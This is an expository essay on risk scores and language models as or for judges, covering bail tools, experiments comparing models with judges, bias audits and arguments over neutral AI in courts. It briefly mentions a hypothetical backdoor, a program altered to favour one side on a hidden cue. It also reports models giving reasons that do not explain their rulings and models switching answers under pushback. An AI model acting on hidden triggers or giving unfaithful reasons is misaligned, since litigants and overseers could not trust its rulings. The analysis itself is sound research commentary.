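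Judges were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy, so a judge may understand such a score and still choose to ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment, but with slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. This estimate is less reliable than the bail simulations because they had to assume that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same scores.

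Randomised trials show more clearly how scores affect decisions. In Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see the PSA's assessment of each arrested person. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reported early results, which hinted that the PSA might make judges more lenient with women and stricter with risky men. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) later found that judges made mistakes about cash bail about as often with the PSA's recommendations as without them, among men and women and across races.

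The judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of the cases where they saw it, but they would often have made the same decision without it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, enough to make a dramatic effect unlikely, but it tested only one tool in one place.

An average of zero can also include judges who use their freedom well and others who use it badly. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override a tool's recommendations. Some did better than the tool. To find out why, the researchers added details from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended, which helped them predict the successful judges' decisions. Those judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges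 were more likely to jail people from out of state, although living out of state is only weakly related to risk.

A court that banned overrides would therefore lose the good ones too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should be able to override a recommendation when the data contain errors or omit something important. But it also cites research in which a rule with only a few cues closely matched British judges' bail decisions. In one experiment, two factors were enough to describe the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. So a judge who believes she is considering the whole person may be using a cruder formula than the risk-scoring tool does.

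A newer trial in Utah also assigned PSA recommendations at random. *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to develop a score based on what would happen under each decision a judge could make. An ordinary risk score would treat two people alike if both had a 30% chance of missing court when released without conditions. But if cash bail would cut the risk to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other, the judge would have a reason to impose it only on the first.

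### How a judge's leanings survive a score

Judges who use a risk score still have to decide how much risk justifies detention. Two judges may both accept that a defendant has a 25% chance of reoffending, but if one detains people above 20% and the other only above 30%, whether he is detained will depend on which judge he gets.

A judge can also trust the score more for some defendants than for others. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have low scores, and the tool recommends releasing them all. If the judge follows it for 90 white defendants but only 75 Black ones, she creates a 15-point gap in release rates, even though the tool's recommendation was the same for everyone. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendations gave longer sentences to Black offenders, which suggests that something similar may have happened there, though the difference might also reflect facts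 the researchers could not see. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson and Doleac as saying that less bias in the scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

Scores can even make a judge's leanings harder to detect. A judge who already wants to imprison someone can cite a high score as if it were independent evidence and not mention a low one. The judge in Loomis's case said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings. That may be true, but an appeal court that sees only the cases in which a judge mentions the score can't tell whether the judge uses scores consistently.

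If judges followed the scores closely, their own leanings would matter less, so outcomes would depend less on which judge a defendant got. But any mistake in the score would then affect every courtroom that used it. When one judge overestimates the danger from people in a heavily policed neighbourhood, a defendant from there may still get a different judge, but that won't help him if all the judges rely on a score with the same error.

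## Language models tested as judges

A risk score gives a judge a single number, but a language model can write a whole ruling with reasons. Some judges already ask such models for help. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and he consulted a model about the word. He found the answer helpful, although the case turned on something else, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

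One helpful answer shows little about how a model would decide cases, so researchers have given models the same test cases they had already given to judges.

### A war-crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the simulated war-crimes appeal in which judges favoured the more sympathetic party and precedent had no detectable effect. US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide the appeal, which came from a real case before an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal question. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier ruling, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

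The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the judges' result. Law students given the same appeal had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to try to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

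The judges' indifference to precedent was probably not due to chance. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and India. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect, with an estimated size smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics and of an irrelevant number that served as a sentencing anchor.

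However, GPT-4o's answers were not clearly better law. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent they used as weak, and a court may have good reasons to depart from a weak precedent. A judge's decision to give it little weight and a model's decision to give it a lot could both be defensible. Treating two defendants differently because one is more likeable is harder to defend.

### A car accident in another state

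The second comparison used a more ordinary dispute, a lawsuit over a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Both sides lived in the same state, but the accident happened in another. The two states had different laws on damages, so each judge first had to decide which state's law applied, which lawyers call choice of law.

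Some judges had to decide as a court in Wyoming would, and others as a court in South Dakota would. Wyoming has a simple rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both sides come from the same state, that will usually be their home state. The two approaches therefore point to different laws:

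| Court | Accident in Kansas, both sides from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both sides from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. The researchers again made one side more likeable, but this time sympathy had no detectable effect. Klerman and Spamann note in their 2021 draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

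Posner and Saran then gave the case to newer models. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they report that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, followed the law in all its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also made no errors, though some other models did.

The judges do not seem to have decided at random, although their 52% accuracy was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two laws. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a private international law blog, the two researchers add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

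This habit could produce the low score almost by itself. Suppose 77% of the judges in each court applied the law of the place of the accident. Then 77% would be right in Wyoming but only 23% in South Dakota, for an average of 50%. Many judges may have consistently applied a rule that South Dakota had abandoned.

The perfect scores also come from a few versions of a single case. Klerman and Spamann had publicly described the case by 2021, so the newer models' training data may have included it, and perhaps its answers.

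### Error or judgment

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as the earlier study did, but they accept that this may be unfair to a judge who is applying a standard. The place of the accident is one of the connections judges must weigh under South Dakota's standard, so a judge could defend treating it as the most important.

A judge in Wyoming has no such defence. She might think it unjust that an injured driver should get less money because of which state the crash happened in. But if she ignores the rule for that reason, she is replacing the law instead of applying it, and the defendant can fairly complain.

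In the war-crimes appeal, the result depended partly on who the defendant was, which is partiality in the root sense of *White*. If the judges had thought sympathy was a good reason for their decision, they could have said so in their opinions, where others could criticise it. They did not, which suggests that they either did not notice its influence or knew it was hard to justify.

Posner doubts that following the law strictly makes a model a better judge. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture in April 2026. Rules sometimes give bad results in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park could block the military truck that Fuller's patriots wanted to put up there as a memorial. An experienced judge may recognise such a case, while a student or a model would apply the rule literally and fine the patriots.

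Neither experiment tested whether judges can depart from rules wisely. Researchers would need to compare cases in which following the rule is plainly absurd with cases in which it is merely unwelcome. Wise judges would depart mainly in the absurd cases. Nearly a quarter of the judges departed from Wyoming's rule in a case about an ordinary car accident, which looks more like error than wisdom.

Posner also points out that models learn from judicial opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out much of what influences them. He says a model can produce plausible legal reasons that don't explain its decision. The war-crimes judges also gave reasons that didn't explain their decisions, but this is easier to detect in a model, because a researcher can change one fact, run the case again and see whether the ruling changes.

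### Unstable answers in hard cases

In the choice-of-law experiment, the researchers could say which answer the law required. Researchers can't do this in a hard case, but they can check whether a model gives the same answer twice. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme turned real cases into 500 legal questions, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and a choice of winner. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. Even so, the models sometimes favoured different parties when given the same question again.

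This is occasion noise that hunger or tiredness can't explain, since a model has neither. A court could reduce it by running the model many times and taking the majority answer. If a model favours the tenant in 60% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will favour her about 83% of the time. That makes the result more predictable, but it doesn't show that the tenant ought to win.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could interpret legal texts as ordinary readers would. It found that changing a question's format could produce a very different answer, and that the models' answers often did not match people's. This is a practical problem for a judge who asks a model what "landscaping" means, because she will probably ask once, in her own words. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann,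 Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

These findings concern a different kind of question from the one on which GPT-5 scored perfectly. In the accident case, a model that correctly identifies the two states' approaches has little left to decide. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme instead chose questions on which appeal judges had disagreed. The models in their study were also older than GPT-5, so newer models may be less unstable.

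### How much the advocate matters

A judge has to let the parties' arguments influence her, or the hearing rule would be pointless, but she shouldn't simply rule for whoever has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) study this tension in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They quote a description of the good judge as someone who avoids both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". They use "persuadability" to mean how much a ruling depends on the advocate's skill when the case stays the same.

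They measure it in hard cases, because in an easy case a competent judge should reach the right answer whatever the lawyers say. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers choose appeals in which at least one judge dissented, and take this as a sign that competent lawyers disagree. They use 15 such appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.
2. Several language models act as advocates and write arguments for each side. Some of these models are better advocates than others.
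3. Another model acts as judge. It receives a summary of the facts and an argument for each side, and it picks a winner.
4. The researchers replace the advocates with stronger or weaker ones, keep the facts unchanged, and see how the rulings shift.

Suppose a model rules for a tenant in 80% of runs when she has a strong advocate and her landlord has a weak one, but in only 30% when the advocates' strengths are reversed. The 50-point swing can't come from the facts or the law, because neither changed. If another model rules for the tenant 60% of the time in both situations, its rulings don't depend on which side has the stronger advocate.

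A judge's swing should be neither zero nor very large. A swing of zero would mean that the parties' arguments made no difference, even in a case that divided appeal judges. A very large swing would favour whichever party could afford the better lawyer or AI system. Nobody knows how large the swing should be, partly because researchers have no comparable figure for human judges.

The reason for the swing also matters, because a strong advocate may win by finding a legal point their opponent missed or by writing more impressively. Suttle and Lillis therefore examine legal content and rhetorical form separately, and compare the models' choices with human experts' views of which arguments are stronger. They also change the order of the arguments, since an impartial judge shouldn't favour a party for speaking first.

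The study used cases from three countries because language models appear to have learned more about American law than about English or Irish law. A model that has already learned the relevant law may be harder to sway, so models should be easier to persuade in the Irish cases. Earlier research, mostly outside law, had found that larger models and those built to reason at length were harder to persuade.

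In most of that research, one speaker tried to persuade a model. Suttle and Lillis found that adding an opponent changes how persuadable a model appears. Results from ordinary conversations with a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a trial.

The experiment still differs from a real appeal. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, condensed each case into five paragraphs, so the judge models received only the details o1 had selected. The advocates were also models, and their arguments may have been more persuasive to other models than to people.

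### Changing one irrelevant fact

The war-crimes experiment tested one extra-legal factor, sympathy. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 such factors in Chinese criminal cases, using 16 models from several countries. The factors included the defendant's sex, ethnicity and education, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

Hu and colleagues started with 1,100 real judgments. They found where each judgment stated a fact such as the defendant's sex, changed only that fact, and asked each model to sentence the defendant in both versions. Repeating this for every factor produced 177,100 different case descriptions. They left out cases in which Chinese law makes the factor relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery case.

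Their first measure is inconsistency, the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the fact does. If *p* is that share for one factor and *w* is the weight given to the factor according to its number of cases, then

inconsistency = sum of (*w* × *p*) / sum of *w*

Suppose a model changes its sentence in 20% of 1,000 cases when the defendant's sex changes, and in 10% of 500 cases when the judge's age changes. Its inconsistency is (200 + 50)/1,500, or about 17%. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with sex or age, because models can give different answers to the same text.

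The second measure is bias, the tendency of the changes to go in one direction. Hu and colleagues compare each case with its altered versions, so differences between crimes can't distort the result.

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, checks whether a model's sentences differ from the real courts' more for one group than another. Suppose the courts sentenced both men and women to 150 months, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both sexes, since it is off by 50 months for each. If it gave men 150 and women 200, it would be both biased against women and less accurate for them.

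Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models, and the biases were most pronounced for demographic factors. Testing 65 factors in 16 models gives 1,040 combinations, and about 52 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A single surprising result, such as an effect of online broadcasts in one model, therefore deserves little weight. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears in many models.

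Models that more accurately predicted the sentences courts had imposed also tended to be more biased. One likely reason is that those sentences reflect some of the same biases, so a model that closely imitates the courts reproduces them. A court that chose the model that best matched its past decisions might therefore get one of the more biased models.

More inconsistent models tended to show less bias, but this is not a reason to prefer them, because random variation in the sentences they give can hide a bias without making anyone's treatment fairer. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer than others, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, and the study predates the models of 2026.

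These results limit what one can conclude from GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy, because a model may ignore one irrelevant fact and respond to another. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as mock jurors in sexual assault cases. It found that the models varied less than people and had a higher threshold for conviction, but showed the same psychological biases as human jurors.

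A smaller experiment suggests that prestige can influence models too. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models from 2025 the same employment discrimination claim against either an ordinary or a prestigious company. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. They awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with about three times in earlier research on people. The higher awards may reflect an assumption that a prestigious company could afford to pay more, which would be somewhat relevant to an award meant to punish. The ratios are also rough, because each model gave only ten answers for each version of the claim, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

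### When every model gives the same answer

Models can also agree too closely with one another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced defendants in two invented cases that 123 retired judges had also decided. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. If every court used such models, a defendant's sentence would depend less on who heard the case. But if reasonable judges can disagree about a case, near-unanimity among models may exclude a legitimate view.

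A study of the Thai bar examination shows how this can happen. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 essay answers, five to each of three questions. All the markers had the official marking rules and a model answer. The main models were Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, all from early 2026.

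The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three main models and 0.36 for the examiners. On two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The whole difference came from the third question, where the examiners' alpha was −0.34, meaning they agreed less than chance would produce.

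On that question, some candidates reached the right result but did not cite the section of the law that decided it. The marking rules didn't specify how serious this was. Two examiners treated it as a small fault and gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10. The third, examiner A, thought the reasoning was unusable without the section and gave them 1 or 2.

None of the 26 models marked the way examiner A did. Twenty-two gave marks in or near the other examiners' range, and three fell between that range and A's. The closest to A was GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model whose average mark was 2.3, but some of its marks fell outside A's range. The models came from many companies and differed greatly in size and price.

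The importance of this finding depends on how common A's reading is among examiners. If a third of examiners shared it, the chance that 26 randomly chosen examiners would all reject it would be (2/3)²⁶, or about 1 in 38,000. If only one in ten shared it, the chance would be about 6%. Three examiners are too few to show which figure is closer. The disagreement also concerned only a few answers, and A may have been too strict.

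Still, the result raises a concern about how people choose and test such models. Developers often pick the model that agrees best with a panel of experts. When the experts are split two to one, this method favours models that agree with the majority, and a high score then hides the minority view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had eight of the models sit the exam, alongside 42 law students. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. A model's exam score did not predict how it marked the disputed answers.

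Shared readings would also make a panel of models less useful, because a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Even three models from different companies may provide little more than one independent opinion.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found similar uniformity on a more open question. Many laws require people to act "reasonably", as when a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time. The researchers asked 500 people and 26 models to give a number for each of 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how long the police should hold a driver at a traffic stop. About half of the people gave the figure they thought reasonable, and the rest gave an ideal figure. The models, from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, each answered every question 20 times.

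The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied much less. Sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. For the landlord's notice, it might answer 24 hours every time, where people would give a range of figures. Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers before comparing the groups. Because people gave more extreme answers, the real difference in spread was probably larger than the measured one.

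The models' answers also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Young thought this kind of standpoint could pass for neutrality. But answers that differ from those in an online survey aren't necessarily further from the law, since the respondents may have been mistaken, for example about how long the government can lawfully detain an immigrant.

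Patel and colleagues also gave the models only one line of facts for each question and told them not to reason. A judge would know why the landlord wanted to enter the flat and whether the tenant had small children. If the models had such details, they might differ more from one another or lean less to one side.

### Judges who use an AI assistant

In all of these experiments the model made the decision, but in most courts that use language models, a judge still decides and the model helps with research or writing. The largest experiment with this arrangement took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on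 technology and law, and the third got the general course without JudgeGPT.

The judges who had specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who took only the general course, mainly for legal research and help with writing. The training also moved them away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as summarising and improving a text. A model is more likely to invent an answer to an open-ended legal question, and the judge has more trouble checking it.

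Courts where more judges had received both the assistant and the training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of what an average district resolves. The judges did not report working longer hours. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have produced many more rulings that people thought worth challenging. But courts record the number of cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers had to infer the gain from differences between districts.

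Mehmood and colleagues also checked for changes in bias by comparing opinions that judges wrote before and after the trial of the assistant began. They found little sign that the assistant changed how the opinions treated women and men, or that it made them more or less favourable to Muslims. This is reassuring only about the language of the opinions. The war-crimes judges' opinions looked neutral too, so neutral wording is weak evidence of a neutral decision. A better test would compare which parties won in cases decided by judges with and without the assistant.

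The finding also shows only whether bias changed, not how much there was. A judge who already treated women unfairly would probably remain just as unfair with an assistant that improved her grammar and summarised her documents. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if judges began asking a model who should win.

American judges have started using these tools without such a trial. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University drew a random sample of 502 federal judges to survey, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly, according to the university's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. They were more likely to use products made for lawyers than general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. The most common use was legal research: 30% of the judges said they used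 AI for it themselves, and 39.8% said others in their chambers did.

Judges who are interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. The true share would be about 13% if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used AI, and about 91% if all of them had. The real figure is unlikely to be near either limit, but we can't tell from the survey whether most federal judges use AI.

Policies on AI vary between judges' chambers. About a third of the judges surveyed allow their staff to use it, a fifth forbid it, 17.6% discourage it without forbidding it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half said their court provided no training in AI, although in Pakistan training had greatly changed how judges used it.

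## What it means to require neutral AI in courts

A housing court that considers using a language model will probably want a neutral one. People use that word for at least six different demands, some of which conflict:

| Demand | What it would mean in the housing court | Can anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in values | The model treats no outcome or mistake as better or worse than another | No human judge does, and no model that has to decide cases could |
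| Indifference to who the party is | A ruling stays the same if only the tenant's name changes | Largely, though judges sometimes fail |
| Equal error rates | The model wrongly rules against tenants of different groups equally often | Sometimes, at the expense of other kinds of equality |
| No lean on contested political questions | The model favours neither side in political arguments about housing | Only where the law settles the question |
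| Fidelity to values enacted by law | The model applies the tenancy laws as the legislature passed them | Mostly, where the law is clear |
| A fair hearing for both sides | The model considers both sides' arguments and can change its ruling because of them | Judges often do, and the evidence on models is mixed |

A judge who has to decide doubtful cases must take some view of which mistakes are worse, even if the view is that all mistakes are equally bad. A model can't avoid this by declining to rule on an eviction, because the tenant would then stay in the flat or lose it by default, and one side would win anyway.

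Applying a statute also means enforcing the values in it. If the legislature lets tenants withhold rent while their heating is broken, it has put the tenants' warmth ahead of the landlord's income, and a court that tried to stay neutral between the two would be disobeying the statute.

The same statute shows why equal win rates are a poor measure of political balance. Tenants might win 70% of heating cases because many landlords leave boilers unrepaired. If the court adjusted the model until each side won half, some tenants would lose even though the law was on their side. A better test is to vary the politics of a case while keeping the law the same. If a lease forbids banners on balconies, for instance, the ruling shouldn't depend on which party a banner supports.

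A model could pass that test and still take a political side where the law is unclear. If the lease forbids only "nuisances", a judge who cares most about free speech may decide that no political banner is a nuisance, while a judge who cares most about property may decide that every political banner is. Both treat left-wing and right-wing tenants alike, but each has taken a position in a political argument.

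Equal error rates usually conflict with other statistical measures of fairness, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Error rates are also hard to calculate in a housing court. Researchers can check a prediction of rearrest against later arrests, but nothing that happens after an eviction shows whether the judge was right. Experts would have to decide which rulings were mistaken, and they would disagree about the hard cases.

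A model can read both sides' arguments, but it may change its decision too easily. The legal scholars Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. When the researchers replied with standard counterarguments, both models consistently changed their answers. A judge who ruled for whoever spoke last would not give the other side a real hearing. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier.

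### Changing the name on a thousand files

Indifference to the party is the easiest of these demands to test. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh suggests giving a program test cases with the same facts but different demographic profiles. He calls this "impartiality by testing".

Here is an example with invented numbers. The court takes 1,000 closed files, leaving out cases in which a tenant's identity matters legally, such as discrimination claims. The model decides each file twice with nothing changed, then a third time with the tenant's name replaced by one more common in an ethnic minority. It must keep no memory of its earlier answers.

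| Compared with the first run | Rulings that changed | Changed against the tenant | Changed in the tenant's favour | Net loss to tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| New name | 45 | 36 | 9 | 27 |

The first row measures noise. Thirty rulings changed even though the files were the same, and the changes cancelled out. In the second row, 36 tenants went from winning to losing, and nine went from losing to winning. The new name therefore led to 27 more losses for tenants per 1,000 cases, a net lean of 2.7 percentage points.

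Compared with the unchanged files, 21 more rulings turned against the tenant and six fewer turned in the tenant's favour, a combined lean of 27. An auditor who only counted changes might understate this lean by subtracting 30 from 45 and concluding that the name affected 15 rulings.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the name made no difference, each changed ruling would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 9 would occur in about one audit in 15,000. The true lean is probably between 1.4 and 4 points. With a test of only 100 files, the court might have seen four rulings change against the tenant and one in favour, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

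Taking the majority answer from many runs would reduce the noise but not the lean. To remove the lean, the court could hide names from the model or ask the developer to retrain it, and then repeat the audit.

A better result next time would not prove the model was fair. Addresses and a tenant's way of writing can also suggest ethnicity, and the test leaves both unchanged. The test also misses unfairness that entered the file before the model read it, for example from a housing inspector who believes landlords more readily than tenants. No audit can show that a lean is exactly zero. If 3% of rulings still changed at random, the court would need about 4,600 files to rule out a lean of half a percentage point, even if the sample showed none. The court therefore has to decide beforehand how large a lean it will accept.

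Volokh points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by giving her the same case twice. Researchers can give the two versions to different judges, as in the anchoring experiments, but then differences between the judges obscure the effect of the name. If tenants win half of their cases and each judge decides one file, a gap of 2.7 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance only with more than 2,600 judges in each group. A court might therefore reject a model for a lean that its own judges share but that nobody has been able to measure in them.

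### Holding AI to the human standard

Volokh thinks courts should judge AI by comparing its results with those of ordinary judges. He argues that an AI judge only has to decide as well as the people it would replace, just as a self-driving car only has to drive as well as the average driver.

He proposes a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average judges decide the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

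Under Volokh's plan, courts could hand over decisions gradually. Programs would begin by drafting opinions for judges to review. If the judges almost never had to correct the drafts, the court could let the program decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes an associate whose work no longer needs checking. Volokh accepts that most American courts would need a constitutional amendment first.

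Parties could try AI judges in private arbitration before they are used in court, since parties to arbitration agree on who decides their dispute. Volokh suggests that consumer groups and businesses choose test cases together and approve a program only if both sides can accept its rulings. Arbitrators have since begun to use such systems. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's April 2026 lecture.

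An AI judge might have several advantages. It would have no friends among the lawyers and no election to win. It could write full reasons for rulings that busy judges now explain in a single line, and people who can't afford a long case might get a decision quickly. It might also be easier to correct. If an audit finds a bias, programmers can change the software and repeat the audit, while a judge who learns that she favours one group can only try to do better.

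But persuasion is a weak test of impartiality. If the cases in the invented audit were close, each of the 36 tenants who lost under the new name could have received a well-argued opinion, and a panel that read those opinions one at a time might have found them all convincing. Only a comparison of the two versions of each case would reveal the bias, so a court that followed Volokh would need his bias tests as well as his contest.

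Comparing AI with human judges also requires an accurate picture of the judges. Chatziathanasiou objects to writers who support AI in courts by citing the hungry judge study, which he does not find credible. One of his examples is the economist Jennifer Doleac, who mentioned hunger and football results when she argued that critics of biased algorithms overlook how biased people are.

Chatziathanasiou warns of "problem gerrymandering", or selecting facts so that a favoured solution seems necessary. He argues that if Israel's legislators had given decisions on early release to an algorithm because of the hungry judge study, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. Exaggeration can also damage trust in the courts. Far-right populists in Germany have used the study to demand less funding for judges and harsher sentences for criminals.

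His warning doesn't weaken the better evidence, such as the gaps between asylum judges in the same court. It also applies to AI's critics. Someone who cites the unstable answers of 2024 models as if models in late 2026 still gave them is choosing facts in much the same way.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

A single model can decide far more cases than a single judge, but that does not by itself justify holding it to a stricter standard. Suppose a country's housing courts hear 50,000 cases a year from tenants with minority names. If a model decided them all with a lean of 2.7 percentage points against those tenants, they would lose 1,350 more cases a year. They would lose just as many if human judges with the same average lean decided the cases.

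A better reason is that every court using the model would repeat its errors, as with a risk score. A tenant could not hope for a judge without those errors, and an appeal might repeat the mistake.

Uniform errors are also easier to exploit. Volokh imagines a program that has learned to respond to certain words because they happened to appear in successful briefs. Lawyers who discovered the words could put them in every brief. Hackers might alter a program so that it favoured one side whenever a hidden cue appeared in a case. Volokh treats security as one of the main practical objections to AI judges.

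Corrections work on the same scale, so one repair could save all 1,350 tenants, whereas retraining hundreds of judges might do very little. But this helps only if someone keeps looking for errors and has the power and a reason to fix them. A company that sells the model to courts may have little reason to disclose its bias. The court should therefore be able to run its own audits, and should repeat them whenever the company updates the model.

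A model's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced its ruling, which Posner named as an obstacle to replacing judges. Volokh replies that people often can't say why they believed one witness and not another. He asks an AI judge only for a convincing justification, not a true account of how it reached the result.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects this answer. He imagines a creature that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the creature can truthfully answer only that certain patterns of words tend to follow others, and this gives Tom no reason to pay. Afrouzi thinks an AI judge would be in the same position even if all its rulings were correct.

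A complete physical description of a human judge's brain wouldn't give Tom a reason to pay either. Afrouzi argues that a judge can also base her decision on reasons, such as the fact that Tom made a promise. The war-crimes appeal suggested that judges don't always do so. Researchers can at least test a model by removing Tom's signed contract from the file to see whether he still has to pay. Passing many such tests wouldn't satisfy Afrouzi, but it would give Tom some assurance that the contract mattered.

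The remaining objection concerns accountability. Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that people will be less willing to accept an unwelcome decision if it seems to come from a machine, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also thinks a judge must be able to empathise with people's "failings and their follies".

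Volokh expects people to get used to AI judges, and notes that American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has to use fertility treatment, while a losing tenant has to obey the court. He also argues that litigants need judgments to be compassionate more than they need the judge to be, and that a panel could assess whether a program's rulings were compassionate.

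Posner argues that judges belong to a complex institution that would be hard to reproduce. They work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure. If a case could go either way, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can criticise a judge by name, and in some places they can vote her out. They can also criticise the officials who chose an AI model, but those officials may know nothing about the case.

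### Who makes the value judgments

Officials who choose and instruct a model take over some decisions that judges now make. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment". They argue that AI moves moral and political choices to another stage of the process without removing them.

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to lodge soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden, for example, asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it would also stop a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. Each answer reflects a familiar way of reading a constitution, so a judge who picks one model over the other may be choosing an interpretation without realising it.

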